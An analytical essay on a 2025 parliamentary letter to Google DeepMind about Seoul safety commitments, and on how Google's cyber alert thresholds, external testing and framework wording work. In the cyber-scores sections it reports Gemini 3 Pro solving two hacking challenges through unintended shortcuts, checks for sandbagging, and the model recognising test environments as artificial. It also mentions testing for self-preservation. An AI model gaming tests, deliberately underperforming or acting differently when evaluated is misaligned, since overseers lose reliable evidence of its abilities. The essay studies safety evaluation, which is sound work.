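On 29 August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Sir Demis Hassabis. TIME and Fortune counted 60 signatories, while PauseAI UK lists 63 on the letter's page. The 63 are 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords (two of them bishops) and 27 members of the devolved legislatures, with ten each from Scotland and Northern Ireland and seven from Wales. They came from at least ten parties and included Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their own MPs asking for support. The 14 MPs, about 2% of the Commons, signed as individuals and not on behalf of Parliament.

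The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They cited three of its Seoul pledges: to test models before deploying them, with outside input as appropriate; to be transparent about the process; and to disclose what part external actors play in it. They wrote that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and had published a "minimal" model card a month later, with no substantive detail about external evaluations. It had also refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model.

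The signatories' description of the model card was out of date by August. It fits the version of 16 April, published 22 days after the model's release, but they did not mention the much fuller card of May or the technical report of June. Their complaint about the outside testers was more current. According to PauseAI, Google had still not named the testers in any of these documents or said whether they included a government.

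The signatories asked Google to define a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models. They also wanted Google to name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing each release, and to give the exact dates of their tests.

### PauseAI's charges and the wording of the commitments

In a more detailed background document, PauseAI argued that Google went against "the spirit" of commitment I because the first safety report came out almost a month after the release and did not mention external testing. Both complaints are about publication, whereas commitment I is about assessing risks. A company that tested a model thoroughly and considered outside results but published nothing would keep commitment I and break commitment VII, which requires transparency.

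PauseAI only touches on a better argument, which falls under commitment I. The text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments says companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". PauseAI quotes this sentence without the words "internal and", which makes it look like a separate duty to consult outsiders. The full sentence is weaker. It uses "should", although the commitment opens with what companies "will" do, and it lets each company judge what is appropriate, so Google could have decided that its internal results were enough.

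Still, if outside results were not "appropriate" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is hard to say when they would be. Google called the model its most advanced, and Google's own tests showed that it had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks. This argument is weaker if Google had not yet run those tests on 25 March, and the published evidence does not show whether it had.

The preamble to the commitments is firmer about outside testing. In it, the companies affirm best practices that include "internal and external red-teaming" (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) for severe and novel threats. The preamble doesn't qualify this with "as appropriate", but it also sets no date, so Google could satisfy the passage by bringing in outsiders after the release.

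PauseAI's more serious charge is that Google "explicitly violated" commitment VIII by not stating whether governments took part in testing, even after reporters asked. Because the commitment includes the words "if at all", a company can keep it without involving outsiders, but it has to disclose that none were involved.

Google has a few possible defences. The commitment refers to "the process of assessing the risks of their AI models and systems", so a general account of how Google works with outsiders might satisfy it, without a statement for every model. Governments are only one example, alongside civil society, academics and the public. The commitment does not require a company to name its testers or answer journalists, and it has no deadline. On this reading, the reference to "third party external testers" that Google added to the model card on 28 April was an explanation, though it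 gave very little detail.

PauseAI has the stronger argument. Commitment VIII asks companies to explain *how* outsiders are involved, and according to PauseAI the revised card gave no detail about who they were. Google also can't rely on commercial secrecy, because commitment VII lets companies withhold sensitive information only about how they carry out commitments I to VI.

The word "explicitly" is still too strong, because the breach is explicit only if companies must make a separate statement about governments for each model, and the text does not say they must. Google gave the public no answer about government testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro for 157 days after the release, until a spokesperson replied to TIME on the day of the letter. If that silence was a breach, it was procedural, since it has no bearing on how dangerous the model was.

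### When the AI Security Institute got the model

The spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI and a "diverse group of external experts", including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the companies Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google said it had given AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March. This was more damaging than anything in the letter, whose signatories knew only that Google would not say when it had shared the model with AISI.

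Google told Fortune that it stood by its testing and reporting processes and was keeping its public commitments. It said that it puts its models through "rigorous safety checks" during development, including some by AISI and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

Most readers would take this to mean that AISI had checked the model before the public could use it. The statement is accurate only if development continued after 25 March. Continued development would fit Google's earlier argument that the release was experimental. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not become generally available until 17 June, and AISI may have tested it before then. In TIME's account, Google gave no date for AISI's access.

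If outside testers find a problem before release, the developer can retrain the model, add safeguards or postpone the launch. After release, it can still retrain the model or add safeguards, but people can misuse the model in the meantime. Early outside testing also checks the work of a developer that otherwise designs and grades its own tests. This second opinion is most useful when a model is close to a critical capability level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google had to judge whether it was still below the critical capability level.

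Early access would have done less to inform the public about the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies. The main reason to give it a model early is therefore that officials and the developer can act on what it finds.

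Whether the other testers had the model before 25 March is unknown. If AISI had to wait, the others may have too. The model cards are consistent with this, since Google mentioned outside testers on 28 April but not on 16 April. But the first card also left out the results of Google's own dangerous-capability tests, so the omission of outside testers is weak evidence about when they tested the model.

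None of the Seoul commitments required Google to give AISI early access. Commitment I mentions home governments, but Google's is the US government. Google DeepMind, however, has its headquarters in London, and the UK government's announcement listed the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind". If Google DeepMind counts as a separate organisation, its home government is the UK government. Commitment I would then apply more directly to AISI, but Google would still decide whether AISI's involvement was appropriate.

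Google kept similar discretion in version 3.1 of its framework, which lists involving external parties "where required or appropriate" among the core components of such frameworks.

### Objections to the letter

Some people who share PauseAI's concern about AI risk disliked the letter, partly because they thought other companies disclosed less. At the time of the letter, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's card.

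This is a fair point about Google's standing among AI companies. The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C in its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the same grade as OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. But each company made the Seoul promises for itself, and Google is still bound by its own even if another company stays silent. The comparison can also go out of date quickly. By April 2026 xAI was publishing the kind of results it had lacked for Grok 4. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has sections on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

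Google was behind the best of its competitors on outside testers. In its November 2025 review of external testing before release, the Future of Life Institute (2025) could name the groups that had tested a model for Anthropic. It reported that AISI received an early snapshot on 22 September 2025 and tested it for misalignment, including self-preservation and awareness of being evaluated, and that Apollo Research also worked on a pre-deployment version. This is close to what the parliamentarians had asked of Google a few weeks earlier, so their request was evidently practical.

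Another objection is that Google fell short but that these particular commitments matter little. They carry no penalty, and release day may be the wrong moment to focus on. A developer's staff can use a powerful model internally long before customers get it, and on this view most of the risk comes from that internal use. A strict release-day deadline could also lead a company to rush its tests, or pull its safety staff from more urgent work to do paperwork. A deadline of a month after release would avoid some of that.

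Google's record would look only slightly better under such a rule. The model card of 16 April would have been on time, but the revision of 28 April, which almost certainly contained the first dangerous-capability results, would have been three days late.

The best reply to this objection is that there was little else to hold the company to. TIME noted that, without binding regulation, lawmakers and the public had relied largely on voluntary pledges for information about AI's emerging risks. If Google had wanted more time, it could have promised reports within two months of a release, or tests of its strongest model every four months. Instead it signed a text without dates, and most people who read a promise to report on a model will assume the report will come while it is still useful. Transparency about models used only inside a company would also be valuable, but the Seoul text gave the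 parliamentarians stronger grounds for challenging the company over public releases.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, seems to agree with half of the objection. He told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation". The signatories were therefore asking Google to honour a system of pledges that the letter's organiser wanted to replace.

The complaint that PauseAI singled Google out is accurate. Miller said the group was also concerned about apparent violations by other companies, but had focused on Google because of its proximity. Google DeepMind is based in London, so British politicians have more influence over it than over companies based elsewhere, which makes proximity a reasonable basis for a campaign aimed at them. Google DeepMind also had a comparatively good reputation for safety, so a lapse there was less widely known than one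 at Meta or xAI.

The letter is a poor basis for conclusions about the industry, though. Its signatories wrote that Google "would be among the first to abandon" the standards it had helped to set, but the letter does not mention that OpenAI had left a gap of the same length a month earlier.

### Ministers and Parliament

MPs had been asking the government about Google's compliance for two months before the letter. On 24 June 2025, one asked whether the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology would discuss it with Google, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). On 2 July, an MP asked how the Secretary of State had assessed Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

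Feryal Clark, a junior minister, gave both questions the same answer, including a typing error. "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements," Clark wrote. Clark added that AISI was in discussions with all the major developers, and welcomed Google's framework and its "plans to publish safety cases". The reply recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains no assessment of Google's compliance, although the question had asked for one. Parallel Parliament also records that Clark repeated the first two points in reply to a more general question about making every signatory keep its word.

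AISI is part of Clark's department, so the government was in a position to know whether and when Google had supplied AISI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google was declining to give reporters this information. Ministers could have disclosed it in July but did not.

Google responded to the letter in statements to the press, and Hassabis does not appear to have replied publicly to the signatories. In December 2025 the government and Google DeepMind agreed a memorandum of understanding that includes closer work with AISI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords that the memorandum is "non-binding", in an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament. In February 2026 she described the planned work with AISI as joint research and a fuller exchange of technical information about what the most advanced models can do. Later that month, she said that many of the memorandum's commitments were still in their early phases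 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

In January 2026, a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI access to Gemini 3 before deployment, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Narayan added that AISI aims to publish results where possible. The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

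Under this policy, the public depends on the companies for the information the parliamentarians wanted, so commitment VIII is more important than it first appears. The policy does not seem to excuse Google's silence in the spring of 2025. Google may have been respecting the same sensitivities, but secrecy cannot have been essential, because Google disclosed AISI's access to Gemini 2.5 Pro as soon as the letter was about to appear.

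Parliament has kept returning to the wider issue. In May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that the government was building up AISI, developing a sector of firms that check AI systems, and regulating AI at the point of use. A member then asked whether relying on voluntary commitments was insufficient, according to Westminster Brief. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government much the same question in a 2026 letter about an AI incident, along with how confident ministers were that developers' pre-deployment evaluations were robust enough.

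### Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google was much more forthcoming when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the launch post by Pichai and colleagues, says that Google "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and names Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as sources of independent assessments. Google had taken five months to disclose such information about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The post does not say when AISI got access, how long it had the model or what it tested.

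Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the technical account but refers to the testers only as "specialist independent groups" and "third party evaluator(s)", which leaves even their number unclear. The launch post names the groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro, and the report describes what some testers found, but readers cannot match a finding to the group behind it.

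Outside testers who worked through chemical and biological scenarios found that the model might save time for technically trained users. It gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them, because its answers lacked detail and added little to public sources. For radiological and nuclear risks, testers rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels, the highest of which is "catastrophic". They judged its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift.

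Google says that the testers chose their own methods and that their results informed its decision on whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached a critical capability level. It had never claimed that outside testing played a part in that decision for Gemini 2.5 Pro's release. However, the testers worked on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google relied on its own evaluations to conclude that the final version was not materially more capable.

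The report does name one outside laboratory, Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a randomised trial of whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices carry out physical laboratory work in a biological threat scenario more than internet access alone does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found, coordinated the trial and paid part of the cost. Google used the preliminary results in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, although the trial had tested an older model.

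A reader of thezvi's review of the Gemini 3 documents was disappointed that Google did not name the external testers, and suggested that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer. The launch post did name testers, but the suggestion would still meet much of the parliamentarians' request without delaying a release. Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode again in a December post about its partnership with AISI, but again did not link any of them to a particular result.

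Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon covered outside testing at greater length. It has a general section on "Independent External Safety Testing" and another on work with other third parties. The chapters on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation also have sections on outside tests. The assessment of whether Argon had reached the capability levels for loss of control, where a model acts against its overseers, has no such section. AISI tested Anthropic's model for this kind of risk in September 2025.

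## How an alert threshold is set and measured

To set an alert threshold, Google has to design a test for a harm it fears and choose a result that should leave it enough time to act. Cybersecurity is the clearest example, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold there and Google has published several models' scores on largely the same challenges.

### From a feared attack to a test

Google DeepMind begins by studying real cyberattacks. For Gemini 3 Pro, it examined at least ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. It divided each attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to the final theft or damage. One or two specialists per case estimated what each stage had cost the attackers, and Google estimated how much of the stage AI could foreseeably automate.

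A model can be very good at one stage of an attack and barely affect the total cost. Suppose a hypothetical attack has four stages costing $250,000 each. A model that made one stage free would cut the total from $1 million to $750,000, and making three stages free would cut it to $250,000. Version 2.0 of the framework set the critical level at a tenfold cut, which here means $100,000, so a model would have to help with nearly every expensive stage to reach it.

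By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, Google had replaced that definition. A model now reaches the critical level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new definition is closer to what Google is worried about, but harder to measure, because Google has to judge how much cheaper an attack becomes, how many more attacks would follow, and how much damage they would do.

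Google can't safely measure how much a model would help real attackers, so it tests the model on hacking exercises as a proxy. A high score suggests that the model could do work that would otherwise require an attacker to have time or skilled people. Google then has to decide how high a score should trigger the alert.

### The safety buffer

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer. It has to be at least as large as the improvement a model could make before the next test.

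The numbers in this example are invented. A test has a scale from 0 to 100, and experts think a score of 80 corresponds to the critical level. Models gain 5 points a month and the developer tests them every three months, so a model can gain 15 points between tests. The alert threshold can therefore be no higher than 65. A model that scores 63 on 1 January sets off no alert, but by the next test on 1 April it will have reached only about 78, which is still below the critical level.

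Now suppose that progress speeds up to 10 points a month and the developer leaves the threshold at 65. The model that scored 63 on 1 January passes 80 in late February, more than a month before anyone tests it again. The developer could lower the threshold to 50, or keep it at 65 and test every six weeks. If the scores might also be off by 5 points, the threshold should be 5 points lower still. As a formula:

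alert threshold = critical score − (monthly gain × months between tests) − allowance for error

Google specified testing intervals only in version 1.0 of the framework, where it aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in "effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms into a single measure. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

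Google made the buffer the same size as the testing interval. It wanted to be confident that a model would set off the warning before it came within a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. If the critical level were 600 units of effective compute (again an invented figure), the warning would have to come by 100 units. A developer that tested at every sixfold rise would then run at least one test between 100 and 600 units.

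In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) dropped both figures but kept the right to test more often, or to adjust the threshold, if the pace of progress made the buffer inadequate. The later rule ties assessments to first releases and material gains in ability. This has the advantage of making testing follow improvements, but outsiders can no longer compare the buffer with a stated interval. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind may also update a threshold after a model has reached it, if the model is still far from the critical level.

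Such a buffer depends on fairly smooth progress. The Gemini 2.5 technical report refers to an "approximate continuity assumption", meaning that abilities should not jump far between one round of tests and the next. A sudden jump could take a model through the whole buffer. Google partly guards against this by running extra tests on any model that might be exceptionally better than its predecessors, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

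### The "key skills" benchmark

The cyber alert is based on a set of exercises that Google calls the "key skills" benchmark. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) explained how Google DeepMind built it in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff, and chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing, malware and denial of service. Within each type they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers.

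Rodriguez and colleagues compared their approach to measuring inflation. Statisticians follow the price of a fixed basket of goods, and this approach would follow the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve. A modest score on a bottleneck could therefore matter much more than a high score on a task that was already cheap.

An outside company, Pattern Labs, supplied 50 challenges that test skills needed at the bottlenecks. It had kept them private, which lowers the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. In each challenge, the model works inside a simulated computer system to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Google sorts the skills into reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Two of the challenges only check that a model can follow basic instructions. Of the other 48, eight are easy, 28 are medium and 12 are hard. Google describes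 the hard ones as being at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional.

Google also had an older suite, which tested whether a model could carry out attacks on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of its 76 easy challenges, 11 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Deep Think solved 73, 13 and 3. Most of the suite had become too easy and the rest was still too hard, so the scores were a poor measure of how far the models had advanced. Google acknowledged that a poor result could not rule out that a model had reached the critical level for uplift, since it might speed up a human attacker at some stage the suite did not cover. Google had retired the suite by the time it reported on Gemini 3 Pro.

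### The scores on the hard challenges

In the first published result, Rodriguez and colleagues found that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, only one of them hard. It often made simple syntax errors, fell back on generic strategies or kept repeating small variations of a failed approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro then solved six of the hard challenges and became the first model to reach the alert threshold.

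| Model | Hard challenges solved | Attempts at each | Set of challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (March 2025) | 1 of 12 | Not stated | Original |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (technical report) | 6 of 12 | 30 to 50 | Original |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 4 of 12 | 50 | A few challenges harder than before |
| "Gemini 2.5 models" (November 2025) | 6 of 12 | 50 to 200, depending on the model | Not stated |
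| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 11 of 12 | 75 | Not stated |

Deep Think is the stronger model, yet it solved 4 hard challenges where Gemini 2.5 Pro had originally solved 6. This is mostly because the two scores come from different versions of the test. According to a note under a chart in Deep Think's model card, Google DeepMind had updated a few of the challenges to make them more realistic, which also made them harder and lowered the scores of older models. On the revised set, Deep Think did better than the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google tested alongside it.

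It is less clear why the figure for "Gemini 2.5 models" was 6 again in November. Google may have repeated the older result, but it more likely ran the models again, since the November report lists 100 attempts per challenge for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least twice as many as before. With more attempts, the models could have again solved the challenges that the revision had made harder. But Google does not say which of the Gemini 2.5 models scored 6, or on which version of the challenge set.

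Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to 11, but it solved two of those challenges through shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them. Without them the score would be 9, still well above 6. The blogger thezvi argued in *Gemini 3* that the shortcuts should worry Google more, since the model had in effect hacked two of the hacking tests. That is a fair point about the model's resourcefulness, though Google says the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier.

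Google also let Gemini 3 Pro search the web and take more steps per attempt than earlier models, and gave it some extra tools. Google warned that this rules out a strict comparison, and said it cared more about measuring the newest model accurately than about keeping conditions constant. That is the right priority for an early warning, because an attacker would use the best tools available, but part of the rise from 6 to 11 may come from the tools.

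### One success in up to 200 attempts

Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one attempt, and it has allowed between 10 and 200 attempts. The number matters a great deal. If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that succeeds only 2% of the time, this gives:

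| Attempts | Chance that the challenge counts as solved |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 75 | 78% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

The same model would therefore usually fail a challenge with 10 attempts and almost always pass it with 200. Google said it had raised the number of attempts for newer models to get a better signal on tasks where success is rare. The Gemini 2.0 models had only 10 to 30 attempts, so comparisons with them somewhat exaggerate the progress. But the number of attempts does not explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts in the November report.

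The rule suits an early warning because a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts today may succeed half the time in a few months, and a developer would want to know about the first success. Some attackers can also keep trying after they fail, though a hundred failed break-ins on a real network would probably alert its owners. But the rule treats a model that succeeded once the same as one that succeeded every time, so Gemini 3 Pro's 11 of 12 is evidence that it can do nearly all of these tasks, not that it does them reliably.

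### Zero out of 13

Google put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold because the model had solved those 11 challenges. To decide whether it had also reached the critical level, Google used a newer set of 13 challenges, developed with the same outside company. The original challenges test single tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The new ones simulate whole attacks, in which the model has to explore a network, break in, find its way around and break in again. They also cover all seven attack types that Rodriguez and colleagues identified.

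Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. Google called the results preliminary but said they confirmed that the model was below the critical level. A score of zero is a strong result under the any-attempt rule. If Google allowed 75 attempts per challenge here too, a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have had less than a one in 10,000 chance of solving none.

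A model might also score zero by deliberately underperforming to avoid being flagged as dangerous. Google ran automated checks for this behavior, called "sandbagging", and found none. In tests in other areas, though, its staff found transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro identified its environment as artificial.

The larger problem is that the new set tests whether a model can complete an attack alone, while the critical level concerns help that saves a skilled attacker a lot of work. A model may give that help even if it can't complete an attack. Google had made this point about its older suite, writing that even partial automation of the key skills could make sophisticated attacks cheaper. Gemini 3 Pro might have finished four of the five stages in every simulated attack and still scored zero, but Google did not publish how many stages it finished.

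Outside testing also gives Google's conclusion some support. The testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still had more trouble with hard ones, which Google considered consistent with its own results. Overall, there is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out a serious attack unaided, but weaker evidence about how much it could help a skilled attacker.

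### The unpublished threshold and the final judgement

Google has not published the score that triggers the cyber alert. It does not appear in the framework or in the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, although the technical report describes alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels. Deep Think still met the threshold with four hard challenges solved, so if the threshold is a simple count of hard challenges, it can't be higher than four on the revised set. But Google may also consider the medium challenges, of which Deep Think solved 17 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.

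Google has revealed slightly more about its threshold for AI research, an average score across a set of research-engineering tasks, though it withheld the exact number here too. It set the threshold above human expert performance because the tasks are short and self-contained and it expected AI to match people on them early. Deep Think averaged 0.96, where 1 is the score of a good human-written solution, and did not reach the threshold.

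There may not always be a number to publish, because under version 3.1 alert thresholds "may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments, and other sources of information". Where a number does exist, keeping it secret has little obvious benefit, because the company that trains Gemini, and could tune it to score just below the threshold, already knows it.

After the tests, cybersecurity specialists review the scores and records of individual attempts, then make the final judgement on whether the model has reached the critical level. Google acknowledges in version 3.0 that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Google's rivals face similar difficulties. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be challenging.

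Experts can notice things that a fixed score doesn't show, such as a model solving a challenge by a shortcut or failing because of a trivial fault in the test. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, its rule is to apply safeguards accordingly. The drawback of relying on expert judgement is that outsiders can see the scores and the verdict but can't check how one led to the other.

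### Moving to a harder test

Google's reasons for finding its models below the critical level changed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro still struggled with many of the hard challenges, which it called the "most representative of real-world scenarios", and it gave much the same reason for Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro then solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, and Google relied on the newer set of challenges instead.

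One objection to this is that a developer could bring in a harder test whenever a model does well on the current one. Every model would then set off the alert, but none would ever be found to have reached the critical level. This could happen even if the developer acts in good faith, because its staff can always point to some way in which the last test was easier than a real attack.

Google replies that the first set of challenges had stopped being informative. With 11 of 12 solved, it could barely distinguish a model slightly above the alert threshold from one far above it. It also tested isolated tasks, whereas real attacks require linking many tasks together. Google says it commissioned the new set because it expected the old one to become inadequate, and version 2.0 of the framework had already allowed for supplementary tests. Google let the alert stand and used the new challenges only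 to decide whether the model had reached the critical level.

The reply gives a convincing reason to build a new test, because a model can score no higher than 12 out of 12 on the saturated one, however dangerous it becomes. But the reply leaves open what result on the new test would count as reaching the critical level. The new test would be a strict safeguard if solving one of its 13 simulated attacks were enough. If a model had to solve most of them, Google would be waiting for something close to an autonomous attacker, which is more than the definition of the critical level requires.

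Google could meet most of the objection by publishing that mark before it tests its next model and reporting how many stages each model completes. It said in November 2025 that it hoped to report more details of the new set. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi found that Google had run the framework's tests but gave only a quick summary of the results in the model card.

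## What the framework says must follow an alert

A few sentences in the framework set out what Google must do after an alert, and Google has rewritten them in every version. In May 2024, it committed to applying safeguards to a model that reached the alert threshold. If the safeguards were not ready, it would hold the model back or add checks such as closer testing. Under the April 2026 version, Google's response to an alert may include moving the threshold.

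### The wording from version 1.0 to version 3.1

Version 1.0 has the firmest wording. In it, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to "apply appropriate mitigations to models that reach evaluation thresholds", its term at the time for alert thresholds. In the post introducing the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) similarly described "applying a mitigation plan when a model passes our early warning evaluations", but added that the plan should weigh benefits as well as risks.

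Even version 1.0 of the framework did not require a hold if a model reached the alert threshold before suitable safeguards were ready. Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests. Either step was meant to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, and that Google deployed no model at that level without appropriate deployment safeguards.

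Safeguards had to follow an alert, but the word "appropriate" left open which ones. Google listed four levels of deployment safeguards and five of security, and the lowest in each list was what it already did for every model. It had not decided which of them each critical level called for and named this as future work. Google aimed to implement version 1.0 by early 2025 and replaced it on 4 February of that year.

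In version 2.0, Google replaced the promise of safeguards with a procedure. After an alert, it was to assess how close the model was to the critical level, analyse the risk, and use the results to inform "the formulation and application of a response plan". Google expected safeguards to be central to "most" plans. If readily available safeguards might not be enough, the plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". If the model was still "quite distant" from the critical level, the plan might add further tests.

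Under version 1.0, Google had to choose between a hold and extra protocols if its safeguards were not ready, but the change from "would" to "may" in version 2.0 allowed it to choose neither. Version 2.0 was firmer about who decides. It required governance bodies "such as" three named councils, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, to review and approve the plan. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' policies, quotes that requirement as Google's entry, next to Anthropic's commitment to take high-risk cases to its board.

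Google dropped both the possible hold on releases and the approval of plans in version 3.0. Losing the hold changed little, because Google had promised only that it might delay a release, which a company can always do. The approval mattered more because it had guaranteed that someone with authority would look at every plan. From version 3.0 onwards, Google requires a governance review only for models that have reached a defined capability level, so reaching an alert threshold does not by itself require one.

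Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance that names no council. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a member of the research organisation GovAI in a personal capacity, called the section "thin". Google does not explain in the section who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

In version 3.0, Google added one sentence about acting early, which states that it applies safeguards throughout a model's life and, "where appropriate", before a model reaches a critical level. Google decides when early safeguards are appropriate, so its sentence is weaker than the rule reported by the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025), that safeguards "must be applied proactively before systems cross dangerous boundaries".

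In version 3.1, Google replaced the option of adding further tests with a different one: the plan may include updating the alert threshold if the risks from the model "remain acceptable" and its abilities "remain distant" from the critical level. This is odd because Google describes alert thresholds in the new glossary as set "marginally earlier" than critical levels. A model that has passed a threshold just below the critical level can hardly be distant from that level, unless the threshold was set in the wrong place.

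The provision makes most sense as a way to correct mistakes. If a developer learns that a test was easier than it had thought, so that even a high score means little, it should move the threshold. But a developer could also use the provision to raise the threshold each time a model crosses it. Outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened, because Google does not publish the cyber threshold.

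Google also changed the glossary, which now defines response plans as plans "to prepare for future models reaching" a critical level. Earlier versions did not limit them to future models. Google also writes that it puts a plan in place when a model reaches "a new alert threshold", which suggests one plan per threshold rather than per model. If so, the plan it made for Gemini 2.5 Pro could cover every later model that crosses the same cyber threshold.

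Version 3.1's change log does not mention the option to move the threshold. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) counts six changes in the log and classes three as editorial, including the glossary. According to the GovAI member's analysis, version 3.1 was also the first that Google published without a press release. Google gave no reason in the new text for changing what follows an alert, although the Seoul preamble calls for one to be given.

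| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards after an alert | "Appropriate mitigations" | Central to "most" plans | Central to "most" plans | Central to "most" plans |
| Hold on deployment or development | Yes, if safeguards are not ready, unless Google adds protocols | Possible | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Option for a model far from the critical level | None stated | Further tests | Further tests | Updating the alert threshold |
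| Approval of the response plan | Not stated | Governance bodies | Not stated | Not stated |

### The case that Google only has to plan

On the narrower interpretation, the planning reading, an alert obliges Google only to assess the model and draw up a plan. The argument starts from Google's firm requirements, which are tied to critical levels rather than alert thresholds. Google wrote in version 2.0 that its process for deployment safeguards "will be applied to models reaching" a critical level. The safety case, the review before release and the recommended level of security belong to the same stage.

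By definition, a model at an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the critical level. Under a rule that first appears in version 3.0 of the framework, Google deems the severe risk acceptable "for further development and deployment" if its assessment indicates that a model has reached no critical level. Google also qualifies the steps it attaches to an alert with "most", "may" or "where appropriate". If all the firm duties come later and the model is already acceptable to deploy, the alert by itself cannot require safeguards.

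The first two premises hold in every version of the framework since 2.0. The third can't be used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because version 2.0 has no rule about which models are acceptable. Version 3.0 has such a rule, but Google added a footnote saying that the rule "does not mean that no mitigations will be implemented" before deployment.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Every version of the framework since 2.0 refers to the "formulation and application" of a response plan, so Google would break the rule if it wrote a plan and never used it. This rules out the simplest form of the planning reading, in which a document is enough, but it doesn't settle what the plan has to contain. Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google could apply a plan that consisted of further tests, at least for a model far from the critical level.

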